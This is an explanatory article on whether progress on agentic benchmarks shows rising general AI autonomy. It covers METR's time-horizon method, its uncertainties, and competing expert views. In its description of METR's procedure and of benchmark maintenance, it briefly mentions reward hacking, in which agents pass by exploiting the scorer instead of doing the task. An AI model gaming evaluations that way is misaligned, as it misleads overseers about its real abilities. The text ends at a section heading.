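# Does Progress on Agentic Benchmarks Show That AI Systems Are Becoming Generally Autonomous?

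## What the dispute is about

A language model is a program, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. An AI agent is a language model running in a loop, where it issues a command, receives the result and picks the next command until it ends its task. Researchers score agents on agentic benchmarks, which are fixed sets of multi-step tasks, mostly in software. Scores have risen very fast since 2024. Evaluators, forecasters, academics and the companies that build the models disagree about whether this rise shows growing general autonomy, meaning the ability to carry out long and varied tasks in real conditions with little human help.

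### From instruction to score

Much of the argument depends on measurements by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests how well models can act on their own. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) describes a METR task that involves speeding up a Python tool for replaying past trades. The task requires writing custom programs for a graphics processor without breaking any of the tool's existing functions. METR hired skilled programmers to do it, and they took about eight hours.

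An agent attempting the task gets the same written instruction and usually the same tools. The model alone can only produce text, so separate software called a scaffold (sometimes a harness) turns that text into action. The scaffold supplies the prompt, runs the commands the model writes, feeds back the output, and handles memory and retries. On the trading tool, an agent might list the files, read the slow function, write a version for the graphics processor, run it, get an error message and fix the error. Each step is one turn of this loop. The run ends when the agent submits its work or uses up its allotted time or tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). A program then scores the result. For this task, it could time the new tool and compare its output with the old tool's.

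METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the rest of the procedure. Before the main test, staff try the model on a small development set and choose a scaffold that suits it, which may be a general-purpose one or a commercial product such as Claude Code or Codex. They then launch six independent runs on every task, about 1,000 in all. They also check for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score by exploiting the scorer instead of doing the task. Language models and keyword searches flag suspect runs, and several people review those runs and decide the scores. METR uses the success rates to compute its headline figure, the time horizon, which is the task length, measured by how long skilled humans take, at which an agent succeeds half the time.

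A score therefore measures a model and its scaffold together. ShellBench, a benchmark of everyday office and personal tasks, appeared in November 2026. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* (2026) reports that on this benchmark OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a scaffold called Pi but lost to it in Claude Code, although the choice of model generally had a larger effect than the choice of scaffold.

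### How far the scores have risen

According to the METR figures that Lee collects, OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, had a time horizon of about 40 minutes. GPT-5 reached about three hours in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about twelve hours in February 2026. That is an 18-fold rise in fourteen months, or a doubling roughly every three and a half months.

The last of those figures is uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, so the rise since o1 could be anywhere from about 7-fold to about 100-fold. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to something like eight or twenty hours. The estimate is imprecise because the model saturated the test, solving so many of the hardest tasks that METR could no longer put an upper limit on its ability. When METR added a stronger Anthropic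 model, Claude Mythos Preview, in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on its task suite.

Scores have risen outside software engineering too, from a much lower base. The Remote Labor Index, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, tests agents on the kind of projects people post on freelance sites such as Upwork. At first, the best agent completed 2.5% of them. About a year later, the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic produced passable work on around a fifth, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*.

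METR has since rebuilt its test with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the results for public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They conclude that the capabilities that matter for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

### The inference, premise by premise

The writer Richard Hanania quotes one of his critics giving the popular version of the argument, which is that several measures of AI capability show exponential growth and that extrapolating them suggests very powerful AI is close. Reaching any such conclusion from the growth requires several steps, which people tend to treat as one.

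1. Scores on agentic benchmarks have risen fast.
2. The rise reflects real ability at the tested kind of task, and is not an artefact of the test.
3. That ability extends beyond the tested kind of task.
4. The ability holds reliably, with little human help, in real conditions.

Therefore, general autonomy is rising.

Hardly anyone rejects premise 1, but people disagree about how fast the scores have risen lately, now that the hardest tasks have become too easy.

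Premise 2 fails to the extent that agents score well for reasons other than skill. Test tasks or their solutions may have been in the training data (contamination), agents may cheat, or the measure of task difficulty may be wrong. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines the last possibility. METR treats the average human time on each task as exactly known. ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous analyst using code mostly written by an AI, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in those times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time therefore deserves more trust than any single horizon estimate. It could also change, however, if METR's stronger programmers worked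 on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.

METR raised the problem with premise 3 early on. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) called it an important limitation that every task in METR's original suite involved software engineering or research. METR's follow-up work found similar exponential trends in other domains, but at different absolute levels, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If so, an agent that can do a day's programming might manage only minutes of some other work.

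Premise 4 combines reliability, independence and real conditions, and agents can do well on one and badly on another. Benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and an automatic check. In a workplace, as Lee points out, tasks depend on other tasks, goals shift, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good. ShellBench is somewhat closer to a workplace, since its emails and calendars include outdated information and phishing messages. The best agents failed more than a third of attempts, UA.News reports, and GPT-6 Astra, the top scorer, succeeded in all three identical runs on fewer than half of the tasks.

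How much of premises 3 and 4 the argument needs depends on whether it concludes that agents have reached a certain level of general autonomy or that their autonomy is growing. If agents are ten times worse in an office than on a test, their general autonomy can still be rising, as long as their office performance is improving too. A gap between test and real-world performance defeats the claim that agents already have a day's worth of general autonomy, but it doesn't defeat the claim that their autonomy is growing unless the gap widens about as fast as scores rise. People on both sides switch between these claims, and distinguishing them resolves much of the apparent disagreement.

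### The claim that scores are a lower bound

Some people think published scores instead understate what agents can do, partly because companies keep their best models to themselves for a time. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased Anthropic models whose training ended between July and October 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi relays the forecaster Peter Wildeford's point that the recent acceleration is visible only if one includes such internal models. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR cautions readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models.

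METR may also underestimate how long its tasks take humans, because its averages leave out failed attempts by human programmers. When ErnestScribbler accounted for these failures, the time horizons rose by 28 to 47%.

These points bear on premises 1 and 2, whereas most sceptics dispute premises 3 and 4. Both camps could therefore be right, since tests may understate what the best agents can do on tidy software tasks while badly overstating what they can do in an ordinary job.

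### Who holds what

METR is more cautious about its time-horizon chart than many of the people who share it. In March 2025 its researchers introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which they opened by conceding that the real-world meaning of benchmark scores was unclear. Its staff now say that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. The November 2026 update gives mixed evidence. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, describes continued exponential gains on some capabilities but weak judgment. When METR had models design new evaluations, its employees found none of them useful.

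Daniel Kokotajlo directs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and was the lead author of *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and rapidly become superhuman. He reads the recent evidence as confirmation of that scenario. Mother Jones quotes him as writing in November 2026, "Unfortunately, it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all." An intelligence explosion is a runaway form of recursive self-improvement, and anyone who expects one in 2027 accepts something close to all four premises, at least for AI research.

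Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, argue that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will arrive through slow adoption and adaptation. Their list of essays, *At a glance*, shows where they think the argument fails. They describe a gap between capability and reliability (premise 4) and report case studies in which agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. They accept that progress is real. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says that people should take recursive self-improvement seriously and that such a discontinuity could overturn his framework, but he denies that any laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Kapoor welcomed METR's move to open-ended tasks.

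Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, has argued for years that neural networks do well close to their training data and break down further from it. On that view, premise 3 is the weakest premise, and higher scores on more software tasks do little to support it.

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, argues that AI systems do worse on real work than on benchmarks. His *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* uses OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. In July 2026 the company's models succeeded without human help 80% of the time only on tasks of about 15 minutes, compared with several hours for similar models on METR's benchmark or in extrapolations from it. Naam admits that the two sets of tasks differ, so the comparison is inexact. He also grants that AI already outdoes people in some narrow fields where a machine can check every answer, and that forecasters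 have repeatedly underestimated progress. He later argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is widening, because the length of tasks the models could handle in OpenAI's internal data grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. If that holds up, it suggests that autonomy is rising more slowly than benchmarks indicate, as well as being lower. But the data cover only one company over a few months, and they still show growth.

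The companies' accounts also differ. METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded that its models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping to build them. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. Two weeks later OpenAI published richer data and, on a similar metric, found only a small increase in its own rate of progress, according to Mother Jones. Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR staff had found most informative. METR takes no money from AI laboratories but depends on their cooperation for access, which its critics hold against it.

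### Why risk assessors care

People who assess catastrophic risk have a particular reason to look at software. A large part of AI research consists of writing and debugging code, so an agent that does this well could speed up the development of its successor. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, argues on these grounds that the chart is a leading indicator of AI progress even though it covers a narrow range of tasks. Someone worried about runaway AI research therefore needs premise 3 to hold only for research itself, including the parts that call for judgment, rather than across most occupations, as an economist asking about jobs in general would. They also need premise 4 to hold inside a few well-equipped companies.

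The question already matters in practice because AI companies tie safety commitments to thresholds for autonomous capabilities. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. They also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

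## General autonomy as a quantity to be measured

An exact definition of general autonomy has to separate task length, task variety and the human help an agent gets. Let S(*k*, *ℓ*, *h*) be the probability that an agent with an amount *h* of human help completes a task of kind *k*, which would take a skilled human time *ℓ*, to an acceptable standard in real conditions. The higher S stays as tasks get longer and more varied and human help decreases, the more general autonomy the agent has.

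METR's time horizon is based on only part of this function, covering software and research tasks done under test conditions with no help beyond the instructions. Like a benchmark score, S describes a model and its scaffold together, as Guo, Hao and colleagues argue in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design.

### Permission, inclination, intelligence and speed

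People also use "autonomy" for the permission an agent has. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, requires the user to approve every action by default, but the user can turn this off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Permission can grow like this without any change in the model. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of Claude Code's stretches of work before stopping grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The increase was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, and Anthropic concludes that users were giving the models less freedom than they could handle. That may be right, but Anthropic sells the product, and its records can't show how giving the models more freedom would have turned out.

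An agent's inclination to act on its own initiative is separate from its ability. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A developer could train it to ask less, and it would then run for longer without becoming more capable.

Intelligence is harder to separate from autonomy, partly because people disagree about what it is. A model without tools may solve a hard physics problem and still be unable to file an expense claim. The AI researcher François Chollet has argued that benchmarks measure skill, which developers can raise with enough training data without giving a model any general ability to reason (recounted in Krakauer 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*). If Chollet is right, an agent trained on every common kind of office work could have a great deal of general autonomy while lacking intelligence in his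 sense.

S does not include speed, though speed matters to anyone paying for an agent. A faster agent finishes sooner, so a measure based on running time would make it look less autonomous. The time horizon avoids this by counting the time a task takes a human. Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak (2026), in *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems*, point out METR's caution that its estimates do not measure how long an agent can operate independently.

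### Two hard cases

Suppose an agent finishes a coding task that would take a programmer a week, but cannot use a website it has never seen. S is then high for week-long software tasks and close to zero for ten-minute web tasks. The agent is highly autonomous in software, but whether it has much general autonomy depends on how one combines the kinds of work. The failure barely lowers an average over tasks, because most tasks don't involve an unfamiliar website. It greatly reduces the number of whole jobs the agent could take over, because most jobs involve one sooner or later. The second measure is closer to what people worried about jobs want to know. Someone worried about automated AI research might reasonably ignore the failure, or expect a better browser tool to fix it.

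Suppose an agent succeeds only when a person writes the specification. Supplying a goal can't by itself count as help, because somebody has to say what they want, just as they would to a human contractor. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Ineliminable Anchor* that developers can automate the execution of a task and the routine checks on it, but that people must still authorize the goal, and any change to it, for as long as the system serves human purposes. A specification often contains much more than a goal, though. If it divides the job into parts, chooses the approach, lists the awkward cases and supplies the tests, its writer has done some of the work, and *h* should include those hours. A sensible standard is to count as help anything beyond the brief that a skilled contractor new to the project would need.

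In real use, limits on ability and limits on permission are mixed together. When Claude Code stopped on its own, the most common reason was to offer the user a choice of approaches (35%). It stopped to get credentials or access in 12% of cases and to get approval in 11%. When users interrupted it, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). Needing credentials or approval reflects limited permission, while needing corrections reflects limited ability. Missing context could reflect either, since a new employee would also need some of it. The percentages are approximate because Claude classified the reasons itself.

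One way to put a number on help is to ask how far apart a person's checks can be. Li and colleagues suppose that each unit of work, such as one cycle of editing and testing, comes out right with probability at least *p* if everything before it was right. A run of L units then comes out entirely right with probability at least *p*^L. To keep that above a target τ, the longest run between checks is

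L* = ⌊ln τ / ln *p*⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. With *p* = 0.95 and τ = 0.5, a person has to check every 13 units. With *p* = 0.99 it would be every 68, so a small gain in the reliability of each step removes most of the checks. The formula leaves out an agent's ability to notice and repair its earlier mistakes, which can make the true interval longer.

### Published definitions

METR treats autonomy as an ability and tests it without human involvement during the run. Anthropic treats it as a characteristic of a deployment, which depends on the model, how the user oversees it, and the product's design. In Anthropic's sense, an agent with little autonomy does exactly what a person asks, and one with a lot decides for itself what to do and how.

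*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2024) grades systems' progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI) by their performance (how well they do tasks) and their generality (how many kinds of task they can do). Anthropic summarizes the paper as treating autonomy as a separate choice about deployment, while Salman and colleagues describe it as treating autonomy as a third dimension of progress. The two descriptions are compatible if greater ability widens the range of autonomy that a user can sensibly choose.

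Anthropic summarizes two other schemes. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels of autonomy by the role of the user, from operator to observer. These levels are useful for designing oversight but are a poor measure of ability, since an agent whose user only watches may still fail at most of what it tries. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) profile each agent on four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. General autonomy, as people use the term in the dispute over benchmarks, involves all four.

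These definitions can make compatible findings look contradictory. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic found that even the top 0.1% of Claude Code's working stretches lasted about 42 minutes, measured by the clock until the agent stopped. Because METR measures human working time and Anthropic measures the agent's running time, the 42 minutes don't show that the five hours are inflated.

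### Construct validity

Construct validity is whether a test measures the property it is said to measure. Intelligence tests raise the same problem as tests of general autonomy, because nobody can observe intelligence directly and compare it with the score. Psychologists instead check whether a test covers all of what intelligence includes, agrees with other measures of intelligence, and predicts the outcomes that intelligence should produce.

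A measure of general autonomy should cover many kinds of work, tasks of many lengths and realistic conditions. Existing benchmarks cover these poorly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) assembled 38 benchmarks for *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and they concede that the collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, that benchmarks often lack realism, and that existing benchmarks come nowhere near covering all economically useful tasks. Even a perfectly built programming test would cover only one kind of work.

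Benchmarks tend to agree on which models are better. Epoch AI, a research organization that collects benchmark results, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks that tested the same models, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. This small drop suggests that category matters less than one might think. However, some of these benchmarks include models released years apart. Newer models beat much older ones on almost anything, so even tests of unrelated skills would rank them similarly. Comparisons among models of the same age would be more informative, but there are fewer of them.

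There is least evidence about what the scores predict. In people, scores on intelligence tests predict job performance, education and health, as Krakauer notes. An equivalent score for agents would predict how much useful work they finish and how much human labour that work takes. Anthropic's internal records offer a little evidence of this kind. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Both changes are what one would expect from rising benchmark scores. But Claude judged the successes, the staff chose the tasks, and nearly all of the work was programming.

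### One scale or a profile

Reporting a single total score assumes that one trait underlies all of a model's answers. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) proves that this must be true if the total captures everything the answers reveal about the model.

The most developed attempt at a single scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which now combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. The method comes from Ho and colleagues, whose work Google DeepMind funded. They assume that model *m*'s score on benchmark *b* is

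score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)).

C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and a model two units above should score 88%. Epoch then finds the values of C, D and α that best reproduce 1,324 known scores from 179 models. Models that never took the same test can be placed on one scale because other models link the tests together. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

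The index predicts other results surprisingly well. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from their capability scores to the logarithm of METR's time horizons and got an R² of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect fit. The median R² for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, predicted the horizons worse than guessing the average would have, even though METR's tasks are mostly software work. A broad mixture of tests therefore did better than a test of the same kind of work, as one would expect if a common ability drives most scores. But part of the fit must come from a shared trend over time, since capability scores and time horizons both rise with release date.

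Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Greg Burnham, looked for what the single number misses. It used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted mixture of scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then the best mixture uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The largest component, which Burnham calls general capability, accounted for about half the variation, and every benchmark that contributed much to it had a positive weight. The second component was only borderline significant, and the rest looked like noise. Burnham named the second component "Claudiness" because five Claude models were at one end of it and five OpenAI models were at the other.

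The largest positive weights in Claudiness went to benchmarks that have agents do office work in a simulated company, operate a computer desktop or build factories in a video game. The negative weights went to video, visual physics and very hard mathematics. So a general capability score mainly leaves out, roughly, how good a model is as an agent compared with everything else it does. If that holds up, a high score is a worse guide to general autonomy than to general problem-solving. It may not, because the component barely stood out from chance, Burnham had to fill in missing scores from similar models, and the data end in 2025.

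The way the index combines scores also makes it a poor match for general autonomy. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, reports that the index uses a model's best score on each benchmark across settings such as the amount of reasoning effort. This is reasonable for finding out what a model can do, but the result may combine several configurations that no user ever runs together as one agent.

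Other analyses also find a strong common factor that does not explain everything. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 4,000 openly available models on six benchmarks, none of them agentic. A model with one general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark best fitted the answers. When the AI models were ranked by the general factor alone, about 90% of those in the top tenth stayed there, but only one from the top 1% stayed in the top 1%. A single score can therefore sort models into broad bands, but it is unreliable for identifying the best ones, which are the main subject of the argument over autonomy.

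The common factor may also be weakening. Krakauer found that on four older benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among models released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. The later group contained just four models, too few to establish a trend, and 64% is still above the 40 to 60% typical of human intelligence tests.

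Burnham offers two explanations for the common factor. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together only because customers want all of the abilities and developers pay to improve them. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. Burnham takes Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent one, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

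The case for a single scale is strongest in the deep world, where the abilities share a cause and a gain in software should carry over to other work. In the contingent world, a single scale is a fair summary of the past, but it would mislead once developers stopped paying to improve some of the abilities. A profile is safer because it would show which abilities had stalled, but it is harder to use, since two agents with different strengths may have no clear ranking.

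If S goes up for every kind of work, general autonomy has risen however one weights them. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that claims about how fast it is rising also need a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same increase in temperature, and that no such scale exists for AI capability. The intervals of the Epoch index come from modelling assumptions, and Lewis compares them to those of IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not the same gain in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. Epoch's index can show that GPT-5 is more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not that another 20 points would be an equally large improvement.

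## How the task time horizon is calculated

AI capability has no natural unit, so METR measures it in human working time. Epoch's index infers both the models' ability and the tests' difficulty from the same scores. METR instead fixes each task's difficulty in advance by timing skilled people on it, then estimates only the models' ability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of the March 2025 paper that introduced the time horizon, describes the method.

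### Choosing and timing the tasks

The original suite had 170 tasks. Most of them, 97, came from HCAST, a METR collection of problems in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning that take people between one minute and 30 hours. One nine-minute HCAST task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the conversion from examples. RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems in machine learning, supplied seven tasks of eight hours each. One of them is to repair a language model whose internal table of word representations is in the wrong order.

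The other 66 tasks are single steps that take people between 1 and 30 seconds, such as choosing from a list the file most likely to contain a password. METR wrote them because early models failed at almost anything longer. GPT-3 failed essentially every HCAST task but got 65% of the short ones right. The task writers did not run any model on the short tasks while developing them, so they could not tailor the tasks to what models were good at.

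To time the longer tasks, METR hired professionals with an average of about five years' experience. They worked in the same software environment as the agents while METR recorded their screens and paid bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. METR's own staff did the short tasks. Altogether, METR used more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours.

The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because human times are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, and because it predicted the models' success better. The ordinary average would make the times about 25% longer, according to METR (2026). Researchers estimated the length of 21 HCAST tasks that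 had no usable human times. RE-Bench tasks all count as eight hours.

Only about half of the human attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. Kwa and colleagues calculated a human time horizon of about an hour and a half, even though METR paid people for up to eight hours per task. The researchers consider this figure artificially low because the payment scheme encouraged people to give up early on a hard task and move on to another.

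### Fitting the curve

Each agent attempts every task several times, about eight in the original paper and six in METR's later evaluations. METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. If a task has a graded score, METR sets the pass mark based on human performance. For example, to pass a RE-Bench task, an agent must match the average score of people who spent seven to nine hours on it.

The next step is to relate success to task length. Let *p* be the probability that an agent passes a task that takes people a time *t*. METR assumes that

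*p* = σ(β(ln *h* − ln *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*).

σ is the same S-shaped curve that Epoch's index uses. METR estimates *h* and β separately for each agent. When *t* equals *h*, the expression inside σ is zero and *p* is 0.5, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. β controls how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

METR chooses the values of *h* and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable, a procedure known as logistic regression. Many tasks are variations on one another, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes. To keep large families of similar tasks from dominating, METR gives each task in a family of *n* a weight of 1/√*n*, so sixteen similar tasks count as much as four unrelated ones.

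Once METR has *h* and β, it can read off the task length for any other success rate:

*t*ₚ = *h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/β).

For the 80% horizon, the bracket is 1/4.

### A worked example

METR originally estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 289 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. These two numbers determine the whole curve.

The calculation is easiest in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In METR's formula, the logarithm of the odds falls by the same amount each time the task length doubles. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write the formula this way in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, but they dispute the assumption that the fall is constant.

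1. A success rate of 50% means odds of 1, whose natural logarithm is 0. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4, whose logarithm is 1.386.
2. Going from 27 to 289 minutes is a factor of 10.7, or 3.42 doublings.
3. The slope is therefore 1.386 / 3.42, or about 0.41 per doubling. (In the formula above, which uses natural logarithms, β is about 0.58.)

Each doubling of task length thus cuts the odds of success by about a third. A task of 578 minutes, twice the horizon, has odds of about 2 to 3, or a 40% chance of success.

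The same slope can be used to calculate a 99% horizon. A 99% success rate means odds of 99 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 99 is 4.595. Dividing that by the unrounded slope of 0.405 gives 11.3 doublings, and halving the 50% horizon of 289 minutes 11.3 times leaves about 7 seconds. Taken literally, this result means that an agent that succeeds half the time on tasks of nearly five hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks as short as picking a file from a list.

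METR has good reasons not to report the 99% horizon. It depends heavily on the slope, which the data determine poorly. If the slope were 0.5 instead of 0.41, the 80% horizon would rise from 27 to about 42 minutes, while the 99% horizon would rise from 7 to about 30 seconds. With only two parameters, the curve also can't fit the easiest and hardest tasks separately.

A few unexpected failures on short tasks can change the estimated time horizon at every success rate. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes failed tasks that should have been very easy, so METR (2026) recalculated its horizons as if it had passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better, and its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. Without the failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve could start higher and drop more steeply.

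Measuring the 99% horizon directly would take far more data. METR estimates that it would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths, and an agent with 99% reliability would still fail only about three of them. Faulty tasks would be an even bigger problem. If scoring mistakes made 2% of the tasks impossible, no model could score above 98%, and every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

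The tasks would also have to be very short, which makes them hard to time. When Kwa and colleagues reviewed recordings of people doing tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they found that 25 to 75% of the time went on reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at nearly the same rate, METR expects the horizon at high reliability to follow a similar trend. That is reasonable, but nobody has measured the trend at high reliability.

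The 7-second figure is therefore better understood as a property of the fitted curve than as a measure of Claude Opus 4.5's ability. The older and weaker Claude 3.7 Sonnet already passed essentially all of METR's tasks of 1 to 30 seconds.

### The confidence interval

A different set of tasks would have given a different horizon. To estimate how much it would vary, METR uses bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples from the data it already has. It draws task families at random, with repeats allowed, then tasks within those families, then runs of those tasks. It does this thousands of times, refitting the curve to each new sample. The range containing the middle 95% of the resulting horizons is the confidence interval.

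For Claude Opus 4.5, the original interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes (about 21 hours). One of the method's main authors, writing for METR, said he had no idea whether the true figure was three and a half hours or six and a half. He added that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

### The trend over release dates

To find the doubling time, METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against the model's release date:

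ln *h* = *a* + *b* × (release date).

The doubling time is ln 2 / *b*. Across 12 frontier models released between 2019 and 2025, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days, with an interval of 166 to 240. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, a factor of 3,300. That is nearly twelve doublings in about six years, which agrees with the fitted line. The doubling time for the 80% horizon was 204 days.

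As Nguyen and Fithian point out, the method does not use release dates to estimate the horizons, so it does not build in the exponential growth. A straight line on a logarithmic scale fit the points well, and Kwa and colleagues found that linear and hyperbolic growth fit them poorly.

The interval around the trend is much narrower than the intervals around individual models' horizons because the errors in those horizons are correlated. Tasks that take people the same time vary widely in how hard they are for AI. If METR happened to pick tasks that are easy for AI, it would overestimate every model's horizon, but the slope of the trend would be much the same.

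The slope of the trend also matters more for forecasting than the exact horizon of any one model. Kwa and colleagues give an example that starts from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days. On those figures, models would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) about 4.8 years after o1. The delay would be only 0.6 years if o1's true horizon were half as long, but 4.8 years if the doubling time were twice as long.

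METR no longer fits the trend to its least reliable measurements, which are those of models with a 50% horizon above 16 hours. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of how coding agents affect the economics of software, follows the same rule. The strongest models measured on the old tasks therefore do not affect the slope.

### Time Horizon 1.1

In January 2026 METR replaced the original version, now called Time Horizon 1.0, with Time Horizon 1.1. METR says it added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. Many of the revised or removed tasks had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or easy opportunities for reward hacking. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved its evaluations from its own software to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute.

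METR re-estimated 14 models. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon rose from 289 to 320 minutes and GPT-5's from 138 to 214, while the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The change of software seems to have contributed little, since three models had nearly identical horizons when METR ran them on the new tasks in both the old and the new software.

Lower estimates for old models and higher ones for new models make the growth look faster. How much faster depends on where the trend starts.

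| Models released since | Doubling time, version 1.0 | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Growth per year, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The 1.0 figure for the whole period is 196 days instead of 207 because it includes models released later in 2025. The 1.1 figure for the whole period still relies on the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not retest.

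The starting date greatly affects any forecast, and the data don't show which one to use. A later start better reflects recent progress if growth really has sped up, but it leaves fewer models to fit, so a couple of unusual ones can change the result. Only 11 of the models in version 1.1 were the best available when they came out. METR also thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so part of the change from 109 to 89 days is due to the tasks.

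The long tasks are a particular weakness because METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31. METR acknowledges that if it systematically over- or underestimates the length of long tasks, it could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025. The extra tasks did make the estimates for strong models more precise. For example, the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times its horizon to 2.3 times.

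### The March 2026 correction

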